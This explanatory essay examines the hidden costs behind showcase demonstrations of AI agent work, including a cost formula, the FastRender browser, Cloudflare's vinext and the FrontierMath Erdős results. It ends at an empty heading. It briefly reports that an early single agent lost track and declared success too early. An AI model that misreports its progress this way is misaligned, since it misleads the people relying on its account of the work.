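# Hidden costs behind showcase demonstrations of autonomous AI work

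## What a showcase is and what goes into its cost

A showcase is a long piece of work by AI agents that its publisher presents as evidence of what AI can do. In showcases, agents have built a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run), ported a large application from one programming language to another, and searched widely used software for security flaws. The write-up usually gives a single price. For example, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* puts the cost of the compiler at just under $20,000.

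That price is the headline cost, and it usually covers only the use of the AI model. The full cost is everything spent to get a result that the user accepts, including failed attempts, the software built around the model, the hours people spent supervising and checking, and later repairs. The difference matters because people draw conclusions from the headline cost. Someone who reads that an agent finds an exploitable flaw for $50 may conclude that any petty criminal will soon be able to do the same, and someone who reads that agents rewrote a program for $1,000 may expect programmers to lose their jobs soon.

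Headline costs measure different things in different projects. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed ten projects of this kind and found reported costs from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relationship to the difficulty of the task. No cost was reported for two of the ten, and for two more the only figure was the monthly price of a subscription.

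### Agents, tokens and attempts

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools so that it can act over many steps. For example, it might open a file, change it, run a test, read the result and continue. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) treat being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the more complex its environment is, the less supervision it needs, and the more the model decides what happens next.

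Ordinary software, called the scaffold or harness, surrounds the model and supplies the task, tools, memory and feedback. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. In its work on long coding runs, Anthropic found that scaffold design substantially affected how well the agents did.

Providers charge for models by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. The list price is the public rate per million tokens, and it differs for input (what the model reads), cached input (text the provider has kept from an earlier step and supplies again at a discount) and output (what the model writes). OpenAI's published rate card for business customers lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million tokens for input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. A run in which an agent reads 1.5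 million new tokens, rereads 15 million from the cache and writes 400,000 would cost $15 + $15 + $20 = $50. Most of the tokens come from rereading because the agent's history goes back through the model at every step. Without the cache discount, the same run would cost $185.

The same token counts would cost 50 cents on GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model on the same card, though a weaker model would probably fail more often. Large customers may have negotiated discounts. List prices also go out of date quickly. The prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, $8 per million tokens for input and $40 for output, are a fifth lower than those of the version before it.

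An attempt is one run of an agent, or a team of agents, at a task, whether or not it succeeds. *ACEM* (El-Ramly, 2026), a proposed cost model for software that agents write, cites evidence that the same model can use up to 30 times as many tokens on one attempt at a task as on another, and that using more tokens does not reliably bring success. The cost of a single attempt is therefore weak evidence of what the next one will cost.

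A verifier then has to judge whether the result is good. It can be a test suite, a program that checks mathematical proofs, or a human expert. An existing test suite costs almost nothing to run again, but experts cost much more. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, each comparison took an expert over an hour to grade. The tasks themselves take a professional seven hours on average.

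### Why showcases exist alongside benchmarks

The usual way to measure a model is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that is usually scored automatically. Benchmarks are cheap per task and allow fair comparison between models, which no showcase offers. But Kapoor and colleagues argue that they can overstate or understate a model's ability. If a task is specified precisely enough to grade automatically, a developer can also train a model on very similar tasks, which raises its score faster than its ability. An agent that could do the work may also be marked as failing because it was stopped by a CAPTCHA (the puzzle websites use to keep programs out).

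Cost also limits benchmarks. A $20,000 run is too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, so benchmark designers keep tasks short and budgets low. As a result, benchmarks mostly don't measure the most a model can do with a generous budget and a little human help, which is what a showcase is meant to find.

Some publishers use showcases for research. Carlini set out to test "what LLMs can just barely achieve today" to prepare for what they will later do reliably. Others want to give early warning. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's review, and they told Apple about the result four weeks before making it public because spammers could use the same method to submit apps in bulk. Other showcases are marketing. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra describes how its engineers used the model to find a memory bottleneck and cut response delays 25-fold,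 and also advertises "lower cost per task". These motives often mix, since many of the researchers work for companies that sell the models. They don't make a headline cost false, but a publisher who wants to show that something is possible has little reason to put a price on the hours of work around it.

A showcase is also limited evidence by design, because a single success under favourable conditions shows that a result is possible but is weak evidence of what a typical attempt would produce. Kapoor and colleagues add that almost every published project they surveyed lacked at least one of four things: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human interventions, public logs, or an account of cost and capability together. Outsiders usually have to work out the full cost themselves.

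### The full cost of an accepted result

The following formula, which comes from none of the works named here, does the rebuilding:

*K* = *S*/*n* + (*c* + *h* + *v*)/*p* + *r*

*K* is the full cost of one accepted result. *S* is the setup cost, spent once on the scaffold, tests, accounts and trial runs before the work starts, and *n* is the number of results the setup eventually serves. Each attempt costs *c* in model usage, *h* in human supervision and *v* in checking, and *p* is the chance that it yields an accepted result. The cost of any repairs that a kept attempt needs before anyone can use it is *r*.

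Dividing by *p* accounts for the failed attempts. Let *N* be the average number of attempts needed. There is always one attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and the user starts over, so *N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*. An agent that succeeds one time in four needs four attempts on average, and the user pays for the model, the supervisor and the check in all four. The repair cost is not divided by *p* because the user doesn't repair discarded attempts.

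El-Ramly's model includes much the same costs. It adds up model usage, human oversight and infrastructure, and increases the token cost by a "revision factor" to account for rejected work. It is still a proposal that has no values for its constants and has not been tested on a real project. Older methods of estimating software costs, such as COCOMO II, start from the size of the program and the human labour it needs, and do not account for tokens.

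Spending more on setup can lower running costs. In a 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues spent about $2.70 searching for a better configuration of a question-answering agent. The new configuration cut running costs by 53% with similar accuracy, and the savings covered the cost of the search after 1,275 questions. These sums are small, but a team that spends a month on its scaffold also recovers that cost only if *n* is large enough.

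The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that *p* is the same each time, but real projects break these assumptions. Suppose an agent succeeds on half its attempts at half the tasks and never at the rest. The average *p* is 0.25, but the first half need two attempts each on average, while the others never succeed, however much is spent. In practice people give up. Patwardhan and colleagues allow for this in their costing by assuming that an expert tries the model a few times and does the job by hand if no result is satisfactory. That limits the loss but adds the cost of the manual work, which *K* leaves out. People also learn between attempts and write better instructions, which raises *p* and means that some of what looked like supervision was really setup.

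The formula also assumes a perfect check. A verifier that accepts bad work makes *p* look too high and *K* too low. For this reason, *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026), a simulation in which language models play employees supervising agents, records acceptance separately from success and counts work that is accepted but wrong as a "shipped defect". In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a narrow measure of electrical distortion gave a few percent for a circuit model whose full spectrum showed about 41%, so even a precise cost per solved task computed with the narrow measure would have been worthless.

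### First-time, average and next-copy cost

An example with invented numbers shows how much the headline cost can leave out. Each attempt uses $50 of model time, as in the token bill above, plus $100 of supervision and $150 of checking. One attempt in four succeeds, repairing each accepted result costs $200, and the setup cost $20,000. The attempts needed for one accepted result therefore cost $300/0.25 = $1,200, or $1,400 with repair. Each result's share of the setup cost is additional.

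| Results served by the setup (*n*) | Setup share | Attempts and repair | Full cost per result (*K*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | $1,400 | $21,400 |
| 10 | $2,000 | $1,400 | $3,400 |
| 100 | $200 | $1,400 | $1,600 |
| 1,000 | $20 | $1,400 | $1,420 |

The headline figure of $50 is accurate for the model usage in one attempt, but the first result cost $21,400. This first-time cost is the number to use when asking whether another group, starting from nothing, could afford to do the same.

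A company with a thousand similar jobs should look at the average cost, $1,420, and should worry about whether the thousand jobs will really materialise, because at ten the average is $3,400. Once the scaffold exists, its owner has a different sum to do. The $20,000 is gone whatever happens, and one more result costs $1,400. This is the next-copy cost, and it is also what an outsider would pay who got hold of a working scaffold for free. (It means another result of the same kind. Duplicating a finished program costs practically nothing.)

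The example also shows that the success rate can affect the total more than the price of model usage. Model usage makes up $200 of the $1,400, so halving the provider's prices saves the user $100. Raising the success rate from one in four to one in two saves $600. *K* is an average, so the actual number of attempts varies. About 6% of such projects would need more than ten attempts, while a quarter would succeed on the first, and their publishers could truthfully report no failures.

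Headline costs can also be too high. A first run often includes experiments and inefficiencies that nobody would repeat, and it is billed at list prices that have since fallen. For the iPhone app, Kapoor and colleagues report a total of about $991 in model usage, but the agent built and submitted the app in 45 minutes for $25. Nearly all the rest was spent checking, over ten days, whether Apple had approved it. The checking was expensive because the team had set the agent to wake every five minutes instead of the scaffold's default of thirty. Partway through, the agent changed its own routine without being told to, and the running cost dropped from $35 an hour to $3. The researchers think changes to the scaffold could cut the total by a factor of ten.

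The researchers spent about eight hours and $50 in model usage on setup. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, setup cost $850, which brings the total for the first app to roughly $1,840, about twice the $991 spent on model usage for the run itself. That total excludes the daily monitoring and the five times someone stepped in. For a spammer submitting a thousand apps, setup would cost only 85 cents an app, and the researchers estimate that possible savings could cut model usage to $100 or less per app. The thousandth app would then cost perhaps a tenth of the $991.

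Even the lower figure assumes that every submission is approved, and one success in one attempt is weak evidence about *p*. The figure also depends on who accepts the work. The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshot has visible formatting errors, but Apple approved it anyway. A spammer needs only that approval, so *v* and *r* are close to zero. A company that wanted its name on the app would have to pay someone to find and fix the broken switch.

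## Stating exactly what was delivered

The formula in the previous section calculates the cost of an accepted result, so an audit must first establish what the result was. Words such as "browser", "from scratch" and "autonomous" can cover very different amounts of work, and publishers often apply them to a shorter period than the whole project took. The web browser that the software company Cursor announced in January 2026, without publishing its cost, shows how important it can be to establish exactly what was delivered.

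### Two accounts of one browser

Cursor sells a code editor with built-in AI agents. On 14 January, Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, wrote in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents had spent close to a week building a browser from scratch. He said they had written over a million lines of code and used "trillions of tokens".

Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, made a bolder claim on X: "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor." He said it had more than three million lines of code and a rendering engine (the part that turns a page's code into a picture on the screen) written from scratch, with its own JavaScript engine. He also wrote that the browser "kind of works". Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that the post drew over six million views. The article's headline added "with no human help".

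Lin gave a fuller and more modest account in an interview with the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). He said the browser, FastRender, began in November as a personal project. Cursor then made it an official research project, which lasted about three weeks and included the one-week run.

Much of the earlier work failed. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that he first asked a single agent for a plan and kept prompting it to "keep going", but it lost track and declared success too early. He then started agents by hand on separate tasks. When he let agents coordinate through a shared file, twenty of them did about as much work as one to three. The scaffold needed several more redesigns before the system could run for a week without anyone stepping in.

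At the peak, about 2,000 agents ran at once, roughly 300 to a machine. The project has nearly 30,000 commits (saved sets of changes), the vast majority from that week. Lin told Willison that the agents made thousands of commits an hour, and later put the peak at about 1,000 an hour. Even if all 30,000 were made that week, the average would be under 180 an hour, so costing the whole week at the peak rate would overstate the work more than fivefold.

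"Autonomous" is accurate for the week itself, because nobody could steer a run once it had started, only stop it. Between runs, though, Lin's team rewrote the instructions to address what had gone wrong. For example, agents told to implement web standards spent their time on obscure features, and they neglected speed until the team set explicit requirements and time limits.

Lin told critics that Cursor never meant to ship a browser. It wanted to see how the scaffold behaved with very many agents, and a browser made a good test because it is large, well specified and easy to check by eye. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't justify saying "we built a browser" in the plain sense of the words. Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed so sharply about FastRender and Carlini's compiler because neither project made clear what it was measuring. They found both projects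 very impressive as evidence that agents can work productively for a long time, but less impressive as software for people to use.

### What people found when they tried it

Two days after the announcement, a pseudonymous programmer tried to compile the code and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly either. Cursor had not identified a working version that outsiders could check against its screenshots. embedding-shapes proposed that anything presented as a browser should at least compile and display a trivial web page.

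Lin replied that the system sometimes left the code in an incomplete state, and he merged a newer snapshot that fixed the build. He had deliberately accepted a small, steady rate of errors because, when he required every commit to be correct, one small error could halt the whole system as many agents all tried to fix it. He later wrote that such a system needs a final clean-up before release. The cost of a usable browser includes that clean-up, even if it falls outside the publicized week.

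By 19 January the repository had working build instructions. In his own post titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) reported that Google's home page looked mostly correct, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge stray plus sign. He found the result very impressive. In the README, Lin called *FastRender* an experimental browser engine and warned that it might not be stable.

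During the interview, Lin loaded Wikipedia, CNN and the project's own GitHub page, which were usable but a little slow. JavaScript was off because an agent had put the JavaScript engine behind a switch while work on it continued. Cursor had delivered an experimental browser engine that outsiders could not compile on the day of the announcement. It could display some real pages, with visible mistakes, but could not run the many web applications that depend on JavaScript.

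### How much was "from scratch"

FastRender used outside code for some of the work that its publishers described as new. Taffy, an existing library, handled flexbox and grid, two of the main systems for arranging items on a page. The agents had copied it into the project and modified it. One agent had also brought in QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, as a stopgap while other agents wrote the project's own. Components from Servo, an open-source browser engine that began at Mozilla, split HTML into its basic units and matched style rules to parts of the page.

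Lin blamed his instructions for not specifying which libraries the agents could use. He suggested that a browser could count as "from scratch" if it used only libraries that other major browsers also use, such as Skia for graphics and HarfBuzz for text. A later run had a list of forbidden libraries. The blogger Stefan Todoran, quoted by the Software Improvement Group, noted that the agents' planning documents used Servo and Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, as guides.

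Some critics went too far the other way and dismissed FastRender as a wrapper around Servo. Willison pointed out that its obvious display errors were evidence against this, since a finished engine would not make them. Gregory Terzian, a Servo maintainer, agreed that the agents had done more than connect existing parts, but called the result "a uniquely bad design".

Line counts don't establish what was delivered. Lin gave a figure of over one million, Truell gave over three million, and Willison later used about 1.6 million. According to Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, the former Mozilla engineer Oliver Medhurst called the code extremely bloated and noted that Servo and Ladybird, another independent browser, do much more with about a million lines each.

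### Estimating the missing cost

A screenshot in Willison's interview allows a rough estimate. It shows the scaffold on one machine on 22 January, after nearly 46 hours of work on page styling. The counter reads 12,900.9 million tokens in and 514.1 million out. OpenAI's list prices for GPT-5.2 at the time were $1.75 per million tokens for input, $0.175 for cached input and $14 for output. If *q* is the share of input that came from the cache, and GPT-5.2 did all the work, the cost in dollars was:

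14 × 514.1 + 1.75 × 12,900.9 × (1 − 0.9*q*)

The output cost about $7,200. The input cost between $2,300 and $22,600, depending on *q*, which the counter does not show. The total for this one machine was therefore between $9,500 and $29,800. The true figure is probably towards the bottom of that range because agents reread so much. At 90% cached, it would be about $11,500.

This covered 46 hours rather than the announced week, and only part of the system. The screen lists nine planning agents and 111 tasks in progress, or about 120 active agents. Scaling from 120 agents to 2,000, and from 46 hours to a full week, multiplies the bill by 61. Lin's "trillions of tokens" gives a second way to estimate the bill, since it must mean at least two trillion. The table assumes the same mix of input and output tokens throughout.

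| Work covered | Tokens | All input cached | 90% cached | No input cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine, 46 hours | 13.4 billion | $9,500 | $11,500 | $29,800 |
| 2,000 agents for a week | 820 billion | $580,000 | $700,000 | $1.8 million |
| Two trillion tokens | 2,000 billion | $1.4 million | $1.7 million | $4.4 million |

The middle row should overestimate usage for the week, because it assumes the peak number of agents throughout, yet its token count is still well short of "trillions". Lin's total may have included earlier runs, or the agents may have used tokens faster during the week than they did on 22 January. Only Cursor's records could resolve this. At list price, the model usage probably cost between several hundred thousand dollars and a few million, and Cursor may have paid less. Someone who mistook the counter's reading for the cost of the browser would put that cost close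 to the $20,000 reported for Carlini's compiler, and could underestimate it by a factor of 100.

None of these figures includes the machines, Lin's time or the work before the official project began.

### The same kind of result from one agent

Annoyed by the publicity around FastRender, embedding-shapes built a browser with a single agent in three days. It has 20,000 lines of code, about one eightieth of FastRender's size. Like FastRender, it is written in Rust. It uses no outside Rust libraries and relies on the operating system only for images and text. When Willison (2026) tried it for *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, it displayed his blog with everything in the right place except for one missing image. The developer, posting as embedding-shape, explained in a forum thread with the same title that the agent ran on GPT-5.2, so a better model doesn't explain the difference.

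Willison had expected a browser to require an elaborate system of many agents and millions of lines of code. The smaller project showed that a skilled engineer with one agent could produce a solid basic renderer. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for the iPhone app, three eight-hour days of the engineer's time would cost $2,400, plus model usage.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to Cursor, because FastRender's agents were also working on a JavaScript engine and other parts of a full browser that the smaller program did not attempt. But users can't yet use the parts that are unfinished. For someone who wants to display simple pages, the FastRender bill is far more than the AI work needs to cost. It is also weak evidence about whether thousands of agents can do something that one cannot, which was the more interesting claim.

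### A low price for a rebuilt framework

In February 2026, the web infrastructure company Cloudflare published Steve Faulkner's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, which reported that one engineer and an AI model had rebuilt Next.js, a widely used framework for making websites, for about $1,100 in tokens. Faulkner called the result, vinext, a "drop-in replacement" that covered 94% of the Next.js 16 API surface, the functions and settings that a developer's code can use.

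Coverage of this kind measures which features are present, not whether each one behaves like the original in every situation. Vinext also could not yet generate static pages when a site is built, and Faulkner told owners of fully static sites that they would probably see little benefit. He labelled the project experimental and warned that it had not been tested with heavy traffic, although one US government site was already using it.

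"From scratch" again needs qualifying, because vinext runs on Vite, an existing tool that compiles and packages website code, and Faulkner's team ported tests directly from Next.js. One commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) argued that Cloudflare could not have built vinext without those tests. Another credited Vite, citing Faulkner's remark that about 95% of vinext "is pure Vite". In context, Faulkner seems to have meant that 95% of the code was not tied to Cloudflare, so the figure is poor evidence of how much Vite contributed.

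Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard* quotes Cloudflare's technology chief, Dane Knecht, as saying that no human hands had been on the keyboard. Faulkner's account is compatible with that claim if the claim refers only to typing code. He spent a couple of hours planning the design with the model, ran over 800 sessions and regularly had to correct its course. A 40-hour week of his time at $100 an hour would have cost $4,000, nearly four times the token bill.

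Security researchers Pedhapati and Jaiswal soon tested the delivered code. For *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare’s vinext*, they ran their company's AI scanner on it overnight and got 45 findings. After dropping minor issues and false alarms, they validated 24 by hand and rated four as critical. Vercel, the company behind Next.js, independently found a few of the same flaws, and Cloudflare fixed the reported problems. Pedhapati and Jaiswal sell security testing, so they had a reason to publicise their findings, but Vercel's findings and Cloudflare's fixes support their results.

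The most serious flaw could expose one user's session to another when requests arrived at the same time. Vinext passed its tests despite this flaw because they sent one request at a time. Next.js also avoids sharing stored responses between logged-in users, but the agents had nothing to copy this protection from because it appeared in neither the documentation nor the tests. Pedhapati and Jaiswal add that first versions written by people are just as fragile, so these flaws don't show that AI did worse than a human team would have. But because of them, $1,100 did not buy a safe replacement for Next.js, even though the 94% may well be correct.

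### Questions to ask of a claim

Before putting a price on a showcase, an auditor should be able to answer these questions:

- Is the claim about the product, or about how long and how well the agents worked?
- Which exact version supports the claim, and can an outsider build and run it from the published instructions?
- What happens when someone gives it tasks that the publisher did not choose, or many users at once?
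- Which features are missing, switched off or only partly finished?
- Which libraries, tests, specifications and earlier designs did the agents start with?
- What did people do before the run, between runs and after it, as well as while it was going?
- Which dates, machines and models does the cost cover, and did that same work produce the version on offer?
- Could a smaller project deliver the same thing to the same user?

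## Counting failed attempts and unreported projects

Once an auditor knows what a showcase delivered, the next job is to find out how often agents failed to deliver it. A publisher may leave out failures by reporting the cost of only the run that worked, or by publishing one project without mentioning others it abandoned.

### Cost per success

The formula given earlier accounts for failed runs by dividing the cost of an attempt by *p*, its chance of success. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) does the same with *c*, the cost of model usage alone, and calls the result, *c*/*p*, the cost-of-pass.

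Suppose one agent costs $10 an attempt and succeeds one time in twenty, while another costs $60 and succeeds half the time. The first costs $200 per success and the second $120. If someone also spends $30 checking each attempt, the cost per success rises to $800 for the first and $180 for the second. The first agent's cost rises more because it produces far more bad work to check.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 open conjectures posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each model got one attempt at every conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and a proof-checking program judged the answers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other four models settled none. Astra's two successful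 runs cost $218 and $247, but its other 66 attempts each used up their $300. Counting those failures, each success cost about $10,000, over forty times the price of a successful run.

Failed attempts often cost more than successful ones, because an agent stops when it succeeds but otherwise continues until its budget runs out. The *c* in the calculation therefore has to be an average over all attempts. In this test the difference was larger than the researchers intended, because they had metered the unreleased model at a cheaper model's prices. The failing attempts actually spent $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by leaving out a third conjecture, which the model had settled for $405. Their $10,000 is a fair estimate for a $300 limit. But by their own figures, the run used about $37,000 of model time and settled three conjectures, or roughly $12,000 each.

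If an agent can never solve a problem, its cost-of-pass is infinite. Erol and colleagues handle this by using either the model or a human expert for each problem, whichever is cheaper. With this method, the expected cost on problems from a 2024 American school mathematics contest was $14.67 with GPT-4o mini and $2.03 with o3-mini. Most of the saving came from problems that no longer needed the expert.

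### When more attempts don't help

Adamczewski and Bloom made many more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets or a different agent configuration. The results show that the formula's assumption of a constant *p* can fail badly.

| Conjecture | Completed attempts | Successes | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #74 | 6 | 6 | $47 |
| #126 | 4 | 4 | $154 |
| #1 | 4 | 2 | $405 |
| #548 | 3 | 1 | $363 |
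| #571 | 3 | 1 | $617 |
| 56 others | 172 | 0 | – |

Overall, 14 of these 192 attempts succeeded, or about 7%. If every attempt had a 7% chance of success, the odds of 172 failures in a row would be a few in a million. The 7% is an average over a handful of conjectures that the model could settle fairly reliably and many more on which repeated attempts failed.

The table also shows how much selective reporting could understate costs without using any false numbers. Someone who published only the cheapest success for each conjecture would report five results for a total of $1,586. The whole effort cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per conjecture settled.

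Attempts by copies of one model can fail together because the copies have the same training and tend to try the same ideas. Their successes can overlap too. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the two disproofs of conjecture #1 are essentially the same, and that the six disproofs of #74 contain three different arguments. AI reviewers can also share blind spots. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a number theory paper that three leading AI systems reviewed over 12 rounds without finding an error. A checking agent that Liu helped develop then found one, although it ran on an older model. If each round independently had a 20% chance of catching the error, all 12 would miss it only 7% of the time. This is a single case, and Liu has an interest in it, but it is a reason to doubt that repeated AI reviews are independent checks.

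Erol and colleagues found something similar with majority voting, in which a model answers the same question several times and its most common answer is used. The small gains in accuracy rarely justified the extra cost. Voting filters out random errors, but not a mistake the model makes most of the time.

A run of failures doesn't prove that a task is impossible, however. An agent with an even chance of settling a conjecture would still have a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row, and the 56 unsettled conjectures got about three attempts each. If all 56 were equally hard, the combined 172 failures would make a success rate above 2% per attempt unlikely, so one success would probably cost at least $15,000 at $300 an attempt. This model may never settle some of the conjectures, however many times it tries.

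### How success falls with task length

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, using 170 tasks in research and software engineering.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that success rates fall with length in the way that a radioactive substance decays. If an agent has the same risk of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

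*p* = 2^(−*t*/*H*)

where *H* is the half-life, which equals METR's time horizon. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time completes two-hour tasks a quarter of the time and four-hour tasks about 6% of the time.

Longer tasks also cost more per attempt. If an attempt costs *a* dollars for each hour the task would take a person, the cost per success is *a* × *t* × 2^(*t*/*H*). The table uses invented values: a half-life of 8 hours, $10 of model usage per hour of human work, and a person who costs $100 an hour.

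| Task length | Cost of one attempt | Chance of success | Cost per success | Cost of a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $80 | 1 in 2 | $160 | $800 |
| 16 hours | $160 | 1 in 4 | $640 | $1,600 |
| 40 hours | $400 | 1 in 32 | $12,800 | $4,000 |
| 80 hours | $800 | 1 in 1,024 | $819,200 | $8,000 |

The agent costs a fifth as much as the person for a day's work and a hundred times as much for two weeks' work, although the hourly price of model usage is the same. The two cost the same when 2^(*t*/*H*) equals the ratio of their hourly prices. Here that ratio is ten, so they break even on a task of about 27 hours. Halving the price of the model adds only one half-life, or 8 hours, to the break-even length, whereas doubling the half-life doubles that length to 53 hours. Under these assumptions, improving reliability therefore extends the break-even length much more than cutting the price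 does.

The bottom rows assume that a failed agent always starts from scratch, which a sensible user would avoid. Suppose the 40-hour task divides into five 8-hour parts, and the user can check each part with a good test before going on. Each part then costs $160 on average, and the whole task costs $800 instead of $12,800. Someone still has to divide the work, write the tests and fit the parts together. This is easiest for software with extensive tests, which showcases often involve, as in the Next.js rebuild. Agents can also notice and repair their own mistakes, in which case the risk of failure per hour isn't constant.

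Ord's curve is also a poor basis for pricing retries on any particular long task, because it describes how the average success rate falls as tasks get longer. That average can hide the same split as in the Erdős results. If half the 8-hour tasks always succeed and half always fail, the half-life is still 8 hours, but retrying achieves nothing. The curve is still a good reason to distrust a price extrapolated from short tasks to long ones.

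### The price of a run that worked

In April 2026 Anthropic described how its model Claude Mythos Preview had searched widely used software for security flaws. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash machines over a network. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run that found the flaw cost under $50, while the whole search of a thousand runs cost under $20,000. It warns that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight" because nobody can know beforehand which run will succeed.

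The two figures differ by a factor of about 400. The average run cost just under $20, so a searcher with only $50 could have paid for two or three runs, with roughly one chance in 400 of including the run that found the flaw. Most of the runs could never have found it, because each agent looked at a different part of the code. Those runs still count toward the cost of finding the flaw, because nobody knew where to look.

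The batch total can also overstate the cost of a finding, because the same thousand runs produced several dozen others. If there were forty findings in all, each equally useful to the searcher, the $20,000 total would come to $500 each. A defender who wants to fix as many flaws as possible might reasonably use the $500 figure, while $20,000 is closer for someone who wants a flaw as serious as the best one in the batch.

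The $20,000 covers only one search that went well. Carlini and colleagues also spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg, a video-processing library used in many programs. Those runs found several flaws, but the one the team describes in detail was not critical, and the team thinks it would be hard to exploit. To estimate the cost of a typical search, an auditor would need to know how much was spent on every program the model examined, including those where it found little of value.

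Counts of discovered flaws can also mislead when they leave out spending. After Anthropic gave outside organisations access to Mythos, the number of serious flaws they reported rose. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that part of the rise could come from a sharp increase in spending, since Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in usage credits. Earlier models might have found some of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. An increase in flaws found per dollar would be better evidence that the model had improved.

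### Why the published project looks better than the typical one

The hindsight error also occurs between projects, where it is much harder to see. Suppose a company starts 20 ambitious projects, each costing $10,000 and each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 64%. If one does, the company can truthfully report that it cost $10,000, even though the company spent $200,000 on all 20. A reader who tries something equally ambitious for $10,000 has a 95% chance of failing.

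Publicizing only the cheapest project understates the typical cost, even if no project fails. Imagine nine successful projects, each equally likely to cost any amount between $10,000 and $100,000. The average cost is $55,000, but the cheapest of the nine, which makes the best headline, will cost about $19,000 on average. With 99 projects, the cheapest would cost about $10,900, although the typical project would cost the same as before.

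The cost of repeating the cheapest project depends on why it was cheap. If the agents were lucky, a second run should cost about $55,000. If the task suited them, a second run may be just as cheap, but a different task will still cost $55,000 on average. The Erdős results show both effects. Conjecture #74 evidently suited GPT-6 Astra, which settled it in all six attempts, but those attempts ranged in cost from $47 to $271.

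A publisher can also select a task that suits the agents before they start work. Lin chose a browser for Cursor's experiment partly because browsers are well specified. This is sensible research practice and does no harm as long as readers don't assume the task is typical. Readers know about the failed designs Lin tried before FastRender only because he described them. A team that abandoned its project at that stage would probably have published nothing.

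### Known success rates in mathematics

Mathematics has an unusual number of cases in which outsiders know how many problems an AI system tried, but there are also well-known complaints about cases in which they don't. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which Adamczewski and Bloom quote, Terence Tao observed that "successes are announced and failures are not" and argued that nobody can work out a success rate without the number of problems tried. He added that publishers often leave out the number of attempts and the computing power, and that skilled users may have steered the system towards an answer.

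Google DeepMind disclosed how many problems it tried when it ran its research agent, Aletheia, on 700 Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, reports that Aletheia addressed 13 of them, five with apparently new solutions and eight that already had solutions in the literature. Liu and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) both count four autonomous solutions instead of five. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on 353 statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. They also tried about 500 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences and resolved 44, according to *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark built from those conjectures.

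| System and problems | Basis for choosing the problems | Tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, Erdős problems | All those the database listed as open | 700 | 4 or 5 | 0.6–0.7% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, Erdős statements | All those already written in a form the proof checker could read | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, integer sequences | An AI model's choice of good candidates | 500 | 44 | 9% |
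| GPT-6 Astra, *FrontierMath Erdős* | Bloom's choice of difficult, interesting problems | 68 | 2 | 3% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because the problems differ so much. Tsoukalas and colleagues had Gemini pick the 500 from 2,649 conjectures, asking for ones that were interesting but not famous and suited to automated proof. Their success rate on these was more than three times their rate on the Erdős statements. Bloom looked for problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal, so settling two of them is a greater achievement than the 3% suggests.

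The counts also need qualification. *From Solvers to Research* warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include answers that Aletheia found in existing papers and the 700 include problems that the database wrongly listed as open. The nine statements that Tsoukalas and colleagues resolved belong to seven problems, only four of which are unambiguously settled. First Proof, in which mathematicians set problems they have solved but not published, avoids some of this trouble because every problem is known to be solvable. In its first round, OpenAI's model solved about five of ten problems and Aletheia solved six. In the second round, seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade across four systems, so a user who relied on any one system should expect no better and probably somewhat worse.

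Of the four projects in the table, only *FrontierMath Erdős* comes with a cost for every attempt.

### The attempts behind OpenAI's autumn proofs

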